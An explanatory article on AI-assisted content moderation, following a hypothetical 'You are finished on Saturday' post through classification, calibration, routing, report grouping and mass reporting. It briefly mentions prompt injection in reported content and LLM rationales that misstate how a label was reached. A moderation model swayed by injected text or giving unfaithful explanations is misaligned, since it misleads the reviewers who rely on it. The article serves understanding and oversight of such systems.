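# AI-assisted content moderation and the decisions reserved for people

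## How a report becomes a decision

Content moderation is how online platforms find posts and accounts that break the law or the platforms' own rules, and remove them or make them less visible. Violations range from spam to death threats. *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), an overview by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, cites a figure of about 100 million enforcement attempts a day in late 2021 at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Machines now make most moderation decisions, according to *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024) by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions.

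Platforms use AI at several points in this work, and a mistake does more harm at some points than at others. Mislabeling a complaint does little harm if a person will read it anyway, but a mistaken permanent ban may cost somebody their income. The dispute is about which of these decisions a person has to make.

In a hypothetical case, a member of a local sports team posts a photograph of a team-mate with the words "You are finished on Saturday", and twelve people report the post. Someone who knows the team may read it as a joke about the weekend's match, or about who is going to lose a place in the side, while a stranger may read it as a threat of violence on Saturday. The words and the picture alone are not enough to tell which reading is right.

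### From posting to appeal

Ofcom based its account of the process on two years of discussions with six companies, including Facebook, YouTube and Reddit. It warns that the account is simplified and that no single service works exactly this way. The order of events is still a good guide.

When the player uploads the post, automated systems first compare it with databases of material the platform has already identified as forbidden, and block it if they find a match. The photograph is new, so the post goes through and other users can see it within seconds.

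The platform may then learn of a possible violation from a classifier or a report. A classifier is a model that gives content a score for each kind of violation. If the score is high enough, the platform may remove the item at once, as is common with spam; otherwise the item waits for review. A report is a message in which a user or organisation, called the reporter, tells the platform that some content or account breaks its rules or the law. Platforms usually ask reporters to pick the broken rule from a list, so the twelve reports about the post may well arrive under different headings, some as violence and others as bullying.

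Moderation depends on reports more for some kinds of harm than for others. Ofcom notes that automated flagging first detected 93.7% of the videos that YouTube removed in early 2023. On Microsoft's Xbox services in late 2022, proactive systems accounted for every enforcement against phishing but only 27.9% of those against adult sexual content. Reports have since regained some importance. *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announcing in January 2025 that for less severe violations the company would wait for somebody to report a problem before acting.

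The reported post now enters a queue, where a machine can prepare the case in three ways. It can attach a provisional classification, such as "possible threat", which sorts the case for review but has no effect on the player by itself. It can group the twelve reports so that one reviewer sees them together. It can also propose a severity level, which affects how soon someone looks at the case.

The order of the queue matters because moderators cannot see everything promptly. If they worked from the oldest item to the newest, a dangerous post that was spreading fast would wait behind a backlog of trivial ones. Meta says it ranks items by how likely they are to break a rule, how quickly people are sharing them and how serious the harm could be. These criteria can conflict. A post seen by forty people in one town scores low on spread, but if it is a real threat, a delayed review could come too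 late to prevent harm.

While a post waits for a moderator, it may stay visible, perhaps lower down in other users' feeds. According to Ofcom, if a platform leaves suspect items up until a moderator has checked them, it wrongly removes fewer harmless ones, but more people see the harmful ones.

A person or an automated system then decides what happens to the post. In the process Ofcom describes, a human moderator reviews the post and either removes it or leaves it up, but may pass a difficult case to a more experienced colleague. Removal can also lead to a sanction against the user, such as a temporary ban on posting or an account suspension. Sanctions that are hard to reverse or seriously harm the user are high-impact restrictions. Examples include a permanent ban, the loss of income and a referral to the police. The Oversight Board points out that an account's history of violations may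 determine whether it receives a heavier penalty next time, so even a light sanction can matter later.

The platform tells the player what it has done and why, and the player may appeal by asking the platform to review its decision. Reporters can often appeal too if the post stays up. The appeal may be the first time anyone learns what the post meant. The player can explain that the team has a match on Saturday, which may not be mentioned in the post or in any of the twelve reports. A form with only an "I disagree" button would give the player no way to explain this. In a decision on a permanently disabled Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers, the Oversight Board (2026) called on social media companies to let users give written reasons for an appeal and to prioritise human review in edge cases.

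Some services don't follow this route. On Reddit, volunteers alone handle reports that a post breaks their own community's rules, while company staff also see reports made under the site-wide policy. The children's app Lego Life has people check every item before it appears, a practice Ofcom found to be uncommon.

### The four possible outcomes

Whoever decides, the result falls into one of four cells.

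| | The post breaks the rules | The post does not break the rules |
|---|---|---|
| **The platform acts** | Correct action: a real threat comes down | False positive: a joke comes down |
| **The platform does not act** | False negative: a real threat stays up | Correct inaction: a joke stays up |

A false positive is content or an account that the platform wrongly treats as violating its rules. In one well-known example, a classifier trained to find nudity removed an Instagram picture showing breast cancer symptoms, posted for an awareness campaign popular in Brazil. Meta's rules allowed such images for medical purposes, and the picture had "Breast Cancer" written at the top in Portuguese. After the Oversight Board took up the case, Meta improved its detection of such context. In 30 days of early 2023, the change helped send to human review about 2,500 items that the system would previously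 have removed.

Two measures summarise the table. Precision is the share of enforcement decisions that were correct, and recall is the share of all violations that the platform caught:

- precision = correct actions ÷ (correct actions + false positives)
- recall = correct actions ÷ (correct actions + false negatives)

Suppose 100 posts on a small service break the rules one day, and the service removes 80 posts, of which 60 are violations. Its precision is 60 out of 80, or 75%, because 20 of the posts it removed were harmless. Its recall is 60 out of 100, or 60%, because it missed 40 violations.

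With a given classifier, a platform can usually improve one measure only by worsening the other. If it requires a higher score before removing a post, it will make fewer wrongful removals but miss more violations. Meta made that choice in January 2025, when Zuckerberg said its filters would need much higher confidence before taking content down. For severe threats, a platform might reasonably require a lower score instead. In either case, someone has to establish what a post meant before assigning it to a cell of the table, which is the hard part for the post about Saturday.

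### From word lists to written policies

The oldest tools follow fixed rules. A word list flags any post that contains a listed term. Matching compares an upload with known files, often using a hash, which is a short digital fingerprint of a file. Both are fast, and matching works well for copies of images that people have already identified as illegal. Neither helps much with "You are finished on Saturday", a post made up of ordinary words and an ordinary photograph.

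Platforms have used trained classifiers since around 2016, according to *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* (Bernard, 2025). Engineers train a classifier on posts that people have already labelled, and it learns patterns it can apply to new posts. This lets it detect much more than a word list can. But it learns the platform's rules only from examples, so when a policy changes, the classifier needs new examples and, Bernard reports, months of retraining.

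A large language model (LLM) is a general text model that can take the written policy itself as input. The method is simple to state. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), the researchers join three texts into one prompt *q*: an instruction, the policy and the content. The model then estimates

P(*y* = 1 | *q*),

the probability that the content violates the policy, given everything in the prompt. It returns a label, that probability and a written rationale. The content part can include more than the post. Their sample prompt has room for the account's name, biography, country, follower count and recent posts, and in the running case a recent post about the weekend's fixture could change the answer.

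When a model applies a written policy, platforms can edit a sentence of the policy and test the effect immediately. They also get what looks like a reason for each decision. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) asked models to explain each decision in two or three sentences and quote the policy passages they had relied on, but only after they had given the decision. An explanation obtained this way may help a reviewer check the decision, but it is weak evidence of how the model reached it.

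Neumann and Turk (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argue that a policy in a prompt does not fully govern what a model does. They discuss gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model that applies a developer's written policy to a post and returns a labelled decision with an explanation. They think cost, bias and weaker performance outside English have so far kept such models from wide independent use.

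Meta has nonetheless moved quickly to use LLMs in moderation. In January 2025 it announced that LLMs would give a second opinion on some content. By March 2026 it was planning to cut back on outside moderators, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which relies on Financial Times reporting, reports that LLMs had by then taken over roughly half of the requests that once went to human moderators, and that Meta aimed to pass 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026.

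### The law, and the division of labour

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied to all online intermediaries in the EU since 17 February 2024, according to European Sources Online. Under the text adopted by the Council of the European Union, a hosting service must let anyone report illegal content (the DSA calls the report a notice), handle the report diligently, and tell the reporter the outcome. If it restricts a user's post or account, it must give that user a statement of reasons, which names the reporter only where strictly necessary. An online platform, unless it is a small firm, must then accept complaints from the reporter or the restricted user free of charge for at least six months. It must decide these complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and not by automated means alone, and it must tell both sides that they can turn to an independent dispute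 body.

Husovec (2024) explains in *Fair Moderation Process* that the duty to accept reports covers only illegal content, while the duties on reasons and appeals also cover breaches of a platform's own rules. The platform would therefore owe the player reasons whether it removed the post as a criminal threat or as bullying under its own rules. If the platform suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, it must also promptly inform the police or judicial authorities.

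Under one proposed division of labour, AI may label a case, group the reports about it and propose how severe it is, while people decide on serious sanctions and appeals. AI does not identify reporters. In the case of the post about Saturday, software could mark the post as a possible threat, group the twelve reports and move the case to the top of the queue. People would decide whether the player loses the account and rule on any appeal. No automated message would tell the player who made the reports. The proposal does not specify who may remove a single post, a step that platforms already automate for spam.

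Meta has adopted part of the division described above. *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* (Meta, 2026) says that people will keep a key role in the highest-risk decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* goes further, giving its expert teams the final decision on those appeals. But an appeal comes after the account has been disabled, and the division would also require a person to be involved in the decision to disable it.

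It is also unclear how easily users can reach such a person. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) reports that Meta employees, speaking anonymously to The Guardian, said it had become much harder to find anyone able to reverse a removal. Meta answered that users can appeal. Both may be true, since a platform can let everyone appeal and still employ too few people to decide the appeals carefully.

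## Provisional classification of reported content

Suppose a model labels the post "You are finished on Saturday" a possible threat, with a score of 0.71. The label is provisional only if the platform uses it to choose a queue for the case rather than to take the post down.

### Labels and decisions

A provisional label meets four conditions:

- It has no effect on the user by itself.
- A person or a later check can change it.
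- It carries its uncertainty, so that a reviewer sees "possible threat, 0.71" instead of "threat".
- The platform records it separately from the final finding.

Recording the model's label separately from the reviewer's finding protects both the platform and the player. If a reviewer concludes that the post was a joke and this finding overwrites the label, nobody can count how often the model was wrong. An unconfirmed label also must not count as a violation in the player's history, because past violations can bring a heavier penalty next time.

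A decision changes what happens to a post, an account or a report. Removing a post, showing it to fewer people and closing reports without action are all decisions, even if a program makes them or the platform can undo them later.

Some cases look like both. For example, a platform might automatically hide every "possible threat" until a moderator has looked at it. If the threat is real, hiding it may limit the harm, and if it is a joke, the player loses only a few hours of visibility. But the label alone has hidden the post, so this case fails the first condition. The platform has made an automated decision that lasts until someone reviews it, which could take days if there is a backlog. It therefore owes the player reasons and a chance to appeal, even if it regards hiding the post as a precaution.

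A label that only reduces a post's reach fails the same condition. The Oversight Board examined a video of hostages taken from Israel on 7 October 2023. Meta had removed the video, then restored it behind a warning screen, limited it to adults and kept it out of recommendations. The Board doubted that such a restriction was justified for posts meant to draw attention to human rights abuses, and it criticised Meta for demoting posts without explanation.

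In another case from the same war, Meta's systems removed footage of a strike in Gaza because of a classifier score, then rejected the user's appeal because of the same score. No human reviewed either decision.

### How a trained classifier produces a score

A classifier trains on labelled posts by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, so that its output matches the patterns in the labels more closely (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025, *Policy-as-Prompt*). When a new post arrives, the classifier converts it into numbers, combines them using the weights, and gives a score between 0 and 1 for each kind of violation. The Saturday post might get 0.71 for threats and 0.40 for bullying.

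OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the classifier has to infer the rule from what the violating examples have in common and how they differ from the harmless ones. If most of the training posts that contained "you are finished" were real threats, the score will be high, even if athletes often use the phrase before a match. The classifier also gives no reason for the score, so a moderator cannot tell whether the words or the photograph raised it.

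### How an LLM produces a label

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends writing the policy for an LLM in four parts: instructions on how to answer, definitions of key terms, criteria that separate violations from permitted content, and short borderline examples. The post to be classified comes after the policy.

The model then writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the prompt asks for "1" for a violation and "0" otherwise, software can use the probability of "1" as the score. The guide also shows a fuller answer with the applicable rule, a confidence level and a short rationale. For the Saturday post, the model might cite the clause on threats of violence and add that the text sets a day for harming the person in the photograph.

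Instructions other than the platform's policy may also affect the label. Neumann, Turk and colleagues point out that instructions set by the company that built the model take priority over the platform's. Reported content may also contain text written to mislead the model, a technique known as prompt injection.

The better method depends on the rule and on how many labelled examples the platform has. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform these models. Such classifiers are also faster and cheaper to run. An LLM is more useful when a harm is new, labelled examples are scarce, or the policy changes often.

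A platform can combine the two methods. For some kinds of content, OpenAI first runs small classifiers tuned to miss very little, then has a slower reasoning model examine the content they flag. With reported posts, users have already done part of this filtering.

### What the stated reason can show

The reason an LLM gives for a label may rest on a misreading of the post, which a moderator who knows the team might notice. It may also misdescribe how the LLM arrived at the label, which nobody can detect just by reading the reason.

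The model writes its reason for a label the same way it writes any other text, by generating likely next words. If the label comes first, the reason cannot have caused it. If the reasoning comes first, it does influence the label, but so does everything in the prompt, including details left out of the reasoning.

Even the letters used to label the options can affect a model's classification. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) had models choose between option A, which flagged the content, and option B, which did not. Hu then swapped the letters for four models on three sets of test items. In four of the twelve combinations, the swap reversed the model's main type of error, from flagging too much to missing too much or the other way round. The policy had not changed, and a rationale that cited it would not reveal that the letters had mattered.

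In its launch post, OpenAI tells developers they can review the model's reasoning to understand how it reaches its decisions. But in the technical report, published the same day, OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain hallucinated content, including language that does not reflect the policy the model was supposed to apply.

A platform can test a model's stated reason for a label by changing the relevant detail in the post. If the stated reason is that the post names a day, the platform can delete "on Saturday" and run the model again. If the score stays at 0.71, the day probably had little to do with the label.

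### How much the wording changes the labels

Palla and colleagues at Spotify tested how far the phrasing of a policy affects the labels. They used 2,115 playlist requests from users, which moderators had labelled as harmless or as one kind of violation. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, labelled the requests under several versions of the policy that differed in style but hardly in meaning. A version with bullet points and sections gave the highest accuracy, and a wordy one gave the lowest.

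Two other versions, one with different punctuation and one more concise, had average accuracies of 0.7890 and 0.7897, a difference well within chance. Yet the model labelled some of the same requests differently under the two versions. A platform that looked only at overall accuracy would miss that the change of wording had given some users different labels, for no reason they could contest.

Hu also reworded the instruction to the models. The main type of error stayed the same in 11 of 12 combinations of model and test set, which suggests that a model's tendency toward one type of error is fairly stable. Even so, Hu compares error rates between models only when the prompt wording and option order are the same.

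Small changes to a prompt's wording can alter labels, so Palla and colleagues propose logging every change and the reason for it. If each provisional label also includes the prompt version and model that produced it, a reviewer can tell whether two similar posts got different labels because their content differed or because someone edited the policy in between.

The length of a policy also matters, though the advice is less clear. OpenAI's guide says that policies of 400 to 600 tokens worked best in early testing, and that adding more policies to the same prompt lowers accuracy slightly. Palla and colleagues found that adding facts and examples to the policy raised accuracy on average, though not equally for every kind of violation. Both may be right, since useful examples can improve accuracy even if unnecessary text lowers it.

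### How accurate the labels are

In an internal test, OpenAI gave its models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference labels on every policy. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model was correct on 46.3% of the texts, and the best system, which OpenAI uses only internally, on 52.2%. This strict scoring lowers the figures, since a model that is right 90% of the time on each of seven unrelated policies would match all seven only about 48% of the time. The measure is still relevant because a platform has many rules, and a report filed under the wrong heading may have to be checked against several of them.

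Hu's main test had a simpler task, deciding whether to flag each item, but covered more models. It used about 1,400 English items, roughly half of them harmful, from seven existing test sets. Six general LLMs and four models built for moderation labelled the items, and three further models served as references.

| Model | Harmless items wrongly flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% |
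| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini (reference) | 10% | 19% |

If a platform used them, Llama-3.1-8B would label most harmless posts as violations, and OLMo-2-7B would miss more than half of the harmful ones. The moderation models wrongly flagged fewer harmless items than the average general LLM, but some missed many harmful ones. ShieldGemma, whose built-in policy covers only four types of harm, missed about half.

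These results do not transfer directly to a platform's moderation queue. The models tested are small, and stronger ones exist. Many of the items are questions to chatbots rather than reported posts, and the models did not apply any one platform's rules. The test is better evidence that models differ in their errors than that a particular platform's labels are this unreliable.

### What the model cannot see

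Some errors occur because the input lacks context, regardless of the quality of the model. In the Saturday case, the input is a photograph and a short caption. It does not show that the two people play for the same team, that there is a match on Saturday, or that they joke like this every week. It also does not show whether they fell out on Thursday, which would make the threatening reading more likely.

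Systems sometimes fail to use context that is available to them. The Oversight Board describes a Polish post that showed a curtain in the colours of the transgender flag, with text that hinted at suicide. The user's biography stated hostility to transgender people. Meta's automated systems missed these clues. A better model might catch them, but it still could not use context it had not been given, such as a fixture list.

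Words can also mean different things depending on who says them. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) examined slurs that members of the targeted group have reclaimed. Neither general LLMs nor systems built for moderation were consistently better at telling reclaimed from derogatory use. Perspective API, an older scoring tool, ranked near the bottom. According to the paper, this suggests that the ability to use context helps.

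People also find such cases hard. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which annotators agreed only moderately about statements with implied hostility. It also cites a study of speech in which "Sorry, I cannot do it for you" sounded neutral or abusive depending on the tone. A written post has no tone of voice, so moderators and models have to guess the intended tone.

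### What a score of 0.71 means

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the label turns out to be right. Among cases that score 0.7, about 70% should be violations:

P(violation | score = *s*) = *s*.

If the model's scores are calibrated, about 71 of every 100 posts that score 0.71 are threats and 29 are not. The moderator cannot tell from the score which group the Saturday post belongs to. The score also depends on how people labelled the comparison posts. If they tended to treat rough humour as a threat, a calibrated score will reflect that habit.

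To measure calibration, researchers sort labels into groups by confidence and compare the average confidence in each group with the share of labels that were correct. If a model is 90% confident on average in 200 labels but only 140 are correct, the gap for that group is 20 percentage points. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of the groups:

ECE = Σ (*n*<sub>b</sub> / *N*) × |accuracy<sub>b</sub> − confidence<sub>b</sub>|,

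where *n*<sub>b</sub> is the number of labels in group *b* and *N* is the total. In Hu's test the error ranged from 0.126 to 0.368 across the six general LLMs, and all six were overconfident, meaning that their confidence exceeded their accuracy.

A simple correction goes a long way. It converts a score *p* into log-odds, divides them by a number *T*, called the temperature, and converts the result back into a score:

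*z* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), corrected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*z*/*T*</sup>).

A temperature above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5. Hu fitted one temperature per model on half of the items, and this cut the calibration error on the other half by a factor of 2.8 to 6. The fitted temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. If 0.71 were an uncorrected score, a temperature of 2.7 would reduce it to 0.58, and a temperature of 9.0 would reduce it to 0.52.

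The correction does not make the labels more accurate, because a score above 0.5 stays above 0.5. It also leaves the cases in the same order. OLMo-2-7B had nearly the lowest calibration error of the six models and still missed more than half of the harmful items. A platform also has to fit the correction to its own reports, because scores calibrated on a test set that is half harmful items will be wrong for a queue with a smaller share of violations.

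An LLM can also state its confidence as a number or a word such as "high". In Hu's test, stated confidence was better calibrated than the uncorrected token probabilities for every general LLM, but the token probabilities were better at separating likely errors from correct labels. Making a model reason at length may not improve calibration. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Performance Predictors* that step-by-step reasoning made the models they tested more confident and worse calibrated, although OpenAI suggests in its guide that a model reasons more carefully if it has to give a rationale.

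### Routing by score

Once a platform has calibrated its scores, it can divide them into bands and route each band differently. The limits below are invented for illustration.

| Score for a threat | Route |
|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | Close the report |
| 0.10 to 0.90 | Send to a person |
| Above 0.90 | Send to a person urgently |

The post about Saturday scores 0.71, so it goes to a person in the ordinary queue. If it is already Friday and the queue takes two days, the reviewer would see a real threat too late, so a platform also needs to estimate how severe the harm could be.

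Calibration matters most in the lowest band, because nobody looks at those cases again. If 1,000 reports have a calibrated score of 0.05, closing them all leaves about 50 violations in place. If the scores are uncorrected and the right temperature is 2.7, a score of 0.05 corresponds to a violation probability of about 0.25, and closing them all leaves about 250.

Closing a report is also a decision under the definition above. It does not hurt the player, but it ends the matter for the twelve people who reported the post and perhaps for a team-mate who is afraid. A platform that closes reports automatically can send moderators a random sample of them to check for violations it missed.

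Setting the limits of the bands means choosing which mistakes to accept. During the war in Gaza, Meta temporarily lowered the confidence its classifiers needed to remove content from Israel and Gaza under several policies. According to the Oversight Board, this made violations less likely to stay up but also led to the removal of a great deal of content that broke no rule. Meta could change what happened to posts without rewriting those policies.

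Hu tested a different way of routing, which sends people the half of the items that the model is least confident about. The error rate on the items left to the machine fell from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, and from 13.6% to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B, but it was still 24.7% for OLMo-2-7B. Routing by confidence works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. Llama-3.1-8B flagged many harmless items with high confidence, and such errors never reach a person.

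### Learning when to pass a case on

Fixed bands treat a score of 0.71 the same way whatever the post is about. In learned deferral, developers instead train a model to pass on the cases that people judge better. The training data must contain the correct answer for each case and also the answer a human reviewer gave. Handing a case over is worthwhile if

(P(model wrong) − P(person wrong)) × cost of an error > cost of a review.

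A case that is hard for the model but easy for a person should go to a person. Human review takes time and has little benefit when a case is equally hard for both.

Bachar and colleagues built a simpler second model, which estimates only whether the LLM's label is correct and sends the case to a person if the estimate falls below a threshold. It uses the LLM's token probabilities, the LLM's stated confidence and two answers that the LLM may give instead of "yes" or "no": that the evidence is insufficient, or that the policy does not settle the case.

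The researchers tested this method with nine LLMs on 1,680 English texts and 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, though two of the models ran only on the videos. They measured how often the method ranks a correct label above an incorrect one, where 50% is chance. For GPT-4o-mini on the texts, the method scored 93.5%, compared with 83.6% for the best simple confidence measure. It sent 16% of cases to people, compared with 37% for the cheapest simple measure. The results on videos were mixed. GPT-4o-mini improved from 84.0% to 88.7%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 75.2% to 68.3%.

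Bachar and colleagues also report large savings, which deserve more caution. Their cost formula adds a cost for each error the platform misses and subtracts the same amount for each error a reviewer catches. A caught error therefore counts twice in favour of review, because it also reduces the number of missed errors. They also assume that the reviewer always corrects the error.

That assumption fails for the Saturday post. The LLM could reasonably answer that the evidence is insufficient, and Bachar and colleagues' scheme would then send the case to a senior reviewer. But a reviewer who gets only the photograph and caption also has to guess, and may lean towards the label already on the screen. Passing the case on helps if the reviewer can look up the team's fixtures, read the earlier exchanges between the two players, or ask the player what the post meant.

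## Grouping reports about the same thing

The Saturday post is easier to judge next to the player's other posts or earlier complaints from the team-mate. Grouping reports about the same item, incident, account or target can show the moderator this material. It also saves work. According to Social Media Today, TikTok received 56,549 user reports of illegal hate speech in the second half of 2025, about only 30,128 separate items. Reviewing each item once, instead of once per report, would cut the number of reviews by 47%.

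### Four kinds of group

| Group | Example from the Saturday case | How software finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Same item | Twelve reports about one post | The post's identification number |
| Near-copies | Screenshots and cropped versions of the post | Perceptual matching |
| Same incident | Other posts about the same quarrel | Embeddings and clustering |
| Same target or account over time | Months of posts aimed at the team-mate | Links by account and date |

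The simplest method is to group reports by item. Software can join the twelve reports by the post's number, whatever heading each reporter chose. It should keep the headings and any comments, because one reporter may have mentioned a fight on Thursday.

According to Meta's *Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025), which covers the first half of that year, people review all notices of illegal content, and duplicates receive the original decision so that outcomes do not conflict. This is reasonable if the later notice adds nothing new. But if a fifth report about a player includes a message in which he describes what he will do on Saturday, a moderator who copied the first decision would ignore the best evidence in the case. Meta does not define a duplicate in the report.

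Software can find near-copies of a picture with a perceptual hash, which changes only slightly when the picture changes slightly, whereas changing a single pixel gives a completely different ordinary hash. One simple version shrinks the picture to a grey grid nine pixels wide and eight high, then records whether each pixel is brighter than its right-hand neighbour, which gives 64 ones and zeros. The software counts the positions where two hashes differ and treats the pictures as near-copies if the count is below a limit, say 10. Raising the limit catches more edited copies but also more unrelated pictures.

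Instagram matches text, links, audio and video as well as images, and Meta says it typically removes anything identical or nearly identical to known violations. But a near-copy can have the opposite purpose, for example if the team-mate posts a screenshot of the threat to ask for help.

Posts about the same incident may share no words or pixels. Someone might write "See you at the weekend, if you can still walk" under a picture of the pitch. To connect this with the Saturday post, software can use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts or pictures. A model learns to give items with similar meanings similar lists. A common measure of the similarity between two lists **a** and **b** is

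similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖),

which is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if they have little in common. A clustering program then forms the groups, for example by joining any two posts with a similarity above 0.8. This simple rule can create chains. If a threat resembles a rude joke, and the joke resembles ordinary talk about the match, all three end up together. Two players in different countries could also post "You are finished on Saturday" on the same day, so a platform needs to check that the accounts, places or times overlap.

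Software can group reports by account or target even when the posts are not similar. It records who wrote each reported post, whom the post names or shows, and when it appeared. It can then collect all the reports about the player's posts, or about posts aimed at the team-mate, whoever wrote them. Grouping by target matters when thirty accounts each post one insult, because none of them has a history of violations. It is also harder than grouping by account, since the posts may use a nickname instead of a tag.

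The platform also has to choose the period over which it groups reports. Seven days is too short to catch someone who sends a threat every month, while two years may join unrelated quarrels and leave the moderator with too much to read. Kath and colleagues describe LLMs that summarise long comment threads for reviewers. Such summaries would help, provided they keep important context, such as a reply that shows both players were joking.

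### Merging too much and splitting too much

If a platform merges cases that differ, one wrong decision spreads to all of them. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) describes such an error in a bank of hashes, which Facebook used to find copies of forbidden images. The cartoon reworked the crest of Colombia's national police to show officers beating a person on the ground. It broke no rule, but Meta mistakenly added it to a bank for criminal organisations, even though the company's process required two reviewers to agree on each addition.

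Facebook then removed copies of the cartoon automatically. One user lost a post that was 16 months old, had three views and had drawn no reports. Of the 215 people who appealed these removals, 210 won, but the cartoon stayed in the bank. The successful appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers, but a month later nobody had acted on it. Meta reversed the remaining removals and the penalties that came with them only after the Board took up the case.

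The full extent of the damage is not public, because Meta barred the Board from disclosing how many posts it had removed. CDT (2022), a US digital rights organisation, noted in its comment on the case that Meta publishes little about the bank. The Board recommended that Meta re-check banked items when appeals against their removal often succeed, and Meta agreed to do so in part, according to its *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*. Similarly, a successful appeal by one user should prompt a check of the whole group of reports.

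Splitting related reports can instead cause a platform to miss abuse. Suppose the player sends the team-mate ten messages, each with a calibrated score of 0.08. If the platform closes every report that scores below 0.10, nobody reads any of them. If the scores are independent, the chance that at least one message breaks the rules is 1 − 0.92<sup>10</sup>, or about 57%. The series may also amount to harassment even if no single message does. In the case of a threatened journalist, the abusive account had repeatedly broken rules on violence, bullying and hateful conduct, according to SMEX, a Lebanese digital rights organisation. A platform that keeps a separate queue for each rule can easily miss this pattern.

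Merge errors are easier to notice than split errors, because users who lose posts tend to appeal. A split error leaves a set of closed reports that each look unimportant on their own. A platform that adjusts its grouping only in response to appeals will therefore tend to make its groups too small. One way to limit both errors is to use broad groups to decide what a moderator sees, but automatically apply a single decision only to reports that are about the same item and add no new facts.

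### What the number of reports proves

Twelve reports look like strong evidence against the player. How strong they are depends on whether the reporters acted independently. Suppose that among posts like this one there is one real threat for every 20 jokes, so the prior odds of a threat are 1 to 20, a probability of about 5%. Suppose also that people are twice as likely to report a threat as a joke. Each independent report then doubles the odds:

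odds after *n* reports = (1/20) × 2<sup>*n*</sup>.

Twelve independent reports give odds of 4,096 to 20, or a probability of about 99.5%.

Now suppose nine of the reports come from supporters of a rival team who agreed in a group chat to report the player. Counting those nine as one leaves four independent reports, so the odds are 16 to 20 and the probability is about 44%. If the group would have reported the player whatever he posted, its reports are not evidence, and the probability based on the other three is about 29%.

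Reports can also share an error even when nobody coordinated them. Twelve people who don't know the team may all misread the joke for the same reason, and a single report from someone who was at training on Thursday could be more informative than all of theirs.

The number of people who saw the post also matters. Suppose 2% of viewers report a real threat and 1% report a joke, so each report still doubles the odds of a threat. With 1,000 viewers, a threat would draw about 20 reports and a joke about 10, so twelve reports are closer to what a joke would produce. Including the 988 viewers who did not report the post in the calculation lowers the probability of a threat to about 0.9%.

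There is limited evidence on how often real reports are right. *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (2015) found that on Yahoo Answers, the number of reports a user sent correlated strongly with the number the site upheld. The researchers concluded that people generally did not abuse the reporting tool. The correlation does not show that most reports were valid, because it would be just as strong if the site upheld exactly a third of each user's reports.

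On Instagram, about 21% of the 414,999 legal notices in Meta's report led to a removal or a restriction. The rest may still have been honest, since people can misjudge what the law forbids. Of the 211 notices from trusted flaggers, organisations that national regulators have approved for this work, 125 (59%) led to removal. That figure leaves out another 339 trusted flagger notices that Meta could not assign to Facebook or Instagram, none of which led to action. If all of them concerned Instagram, the share would drop to 23%.

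### Coordinated mass reporting

Meta defines mass reporting as working together to report an account or content so that the platform wrongly takes it down. *Meta’s Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021) describes a network in Vietnam whose members filed hundreds and sometimes thousands of false complaints against activists and other critics of the government. Meta later removed a mass-reporting network in Indonesia (Meta, 2022).

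People other than governments' supporters have also tried this. *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023) cites a study of the Chinese platform Weibo, where fans of celebrities publicly organised reports against critical posts. The Los Angeles Times' *‘I need my girlfriend off TikTok’* (2021) examines a program written to get creators banned by flooding TikTok's moderators with reports.

These cases show that people attempt mass reporting, but not how often it works. In an article carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Ethiopian creators allege that people sell account takedowns, though the article says the claims need verification. In its reply, TikTok (2026) disputes the evidence and says it acts on violations of its rules, "not the number of reports". It adds that it restored fewer than 5% of the videos it removed in late 2025. That global average reveals little about creators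 who have been targeted, and it counts only the mistakes TikTok corrected.

Mass reporting can also succeed even if the number of reports doesn't affect reviewers' decisions. Suppose reviewers wrongly remove 2% of the harmless videos they check. If a group gets all 50 of a creator's videos reviewed, the chance of at least one wrongful removal is 1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 64%. Some reports may also trigger an automatic response. According to a comment on the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal*, people filed coordinated reports in November 2024 falsely claiming that some Somali journalists had died. Facebook's system then allegedly turned the journalists' accounts into memorials automatically and locked them out.

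A platform can look for coordination in how reporters behave as well as in what they write. Warning signs include accounts that report the same targets in the same order, or a burst of complaints within minutes. Instagram limits how quickly an account can repeat actions, mainly to stop bots. Meta's *Q4 2024 Adversarial threat report* says the company's investigations of influence operations focus on behaviour rather than content, and Meta's *Security* page says the company removes each hostile network as a whole, including networks that engage in mass reporting.

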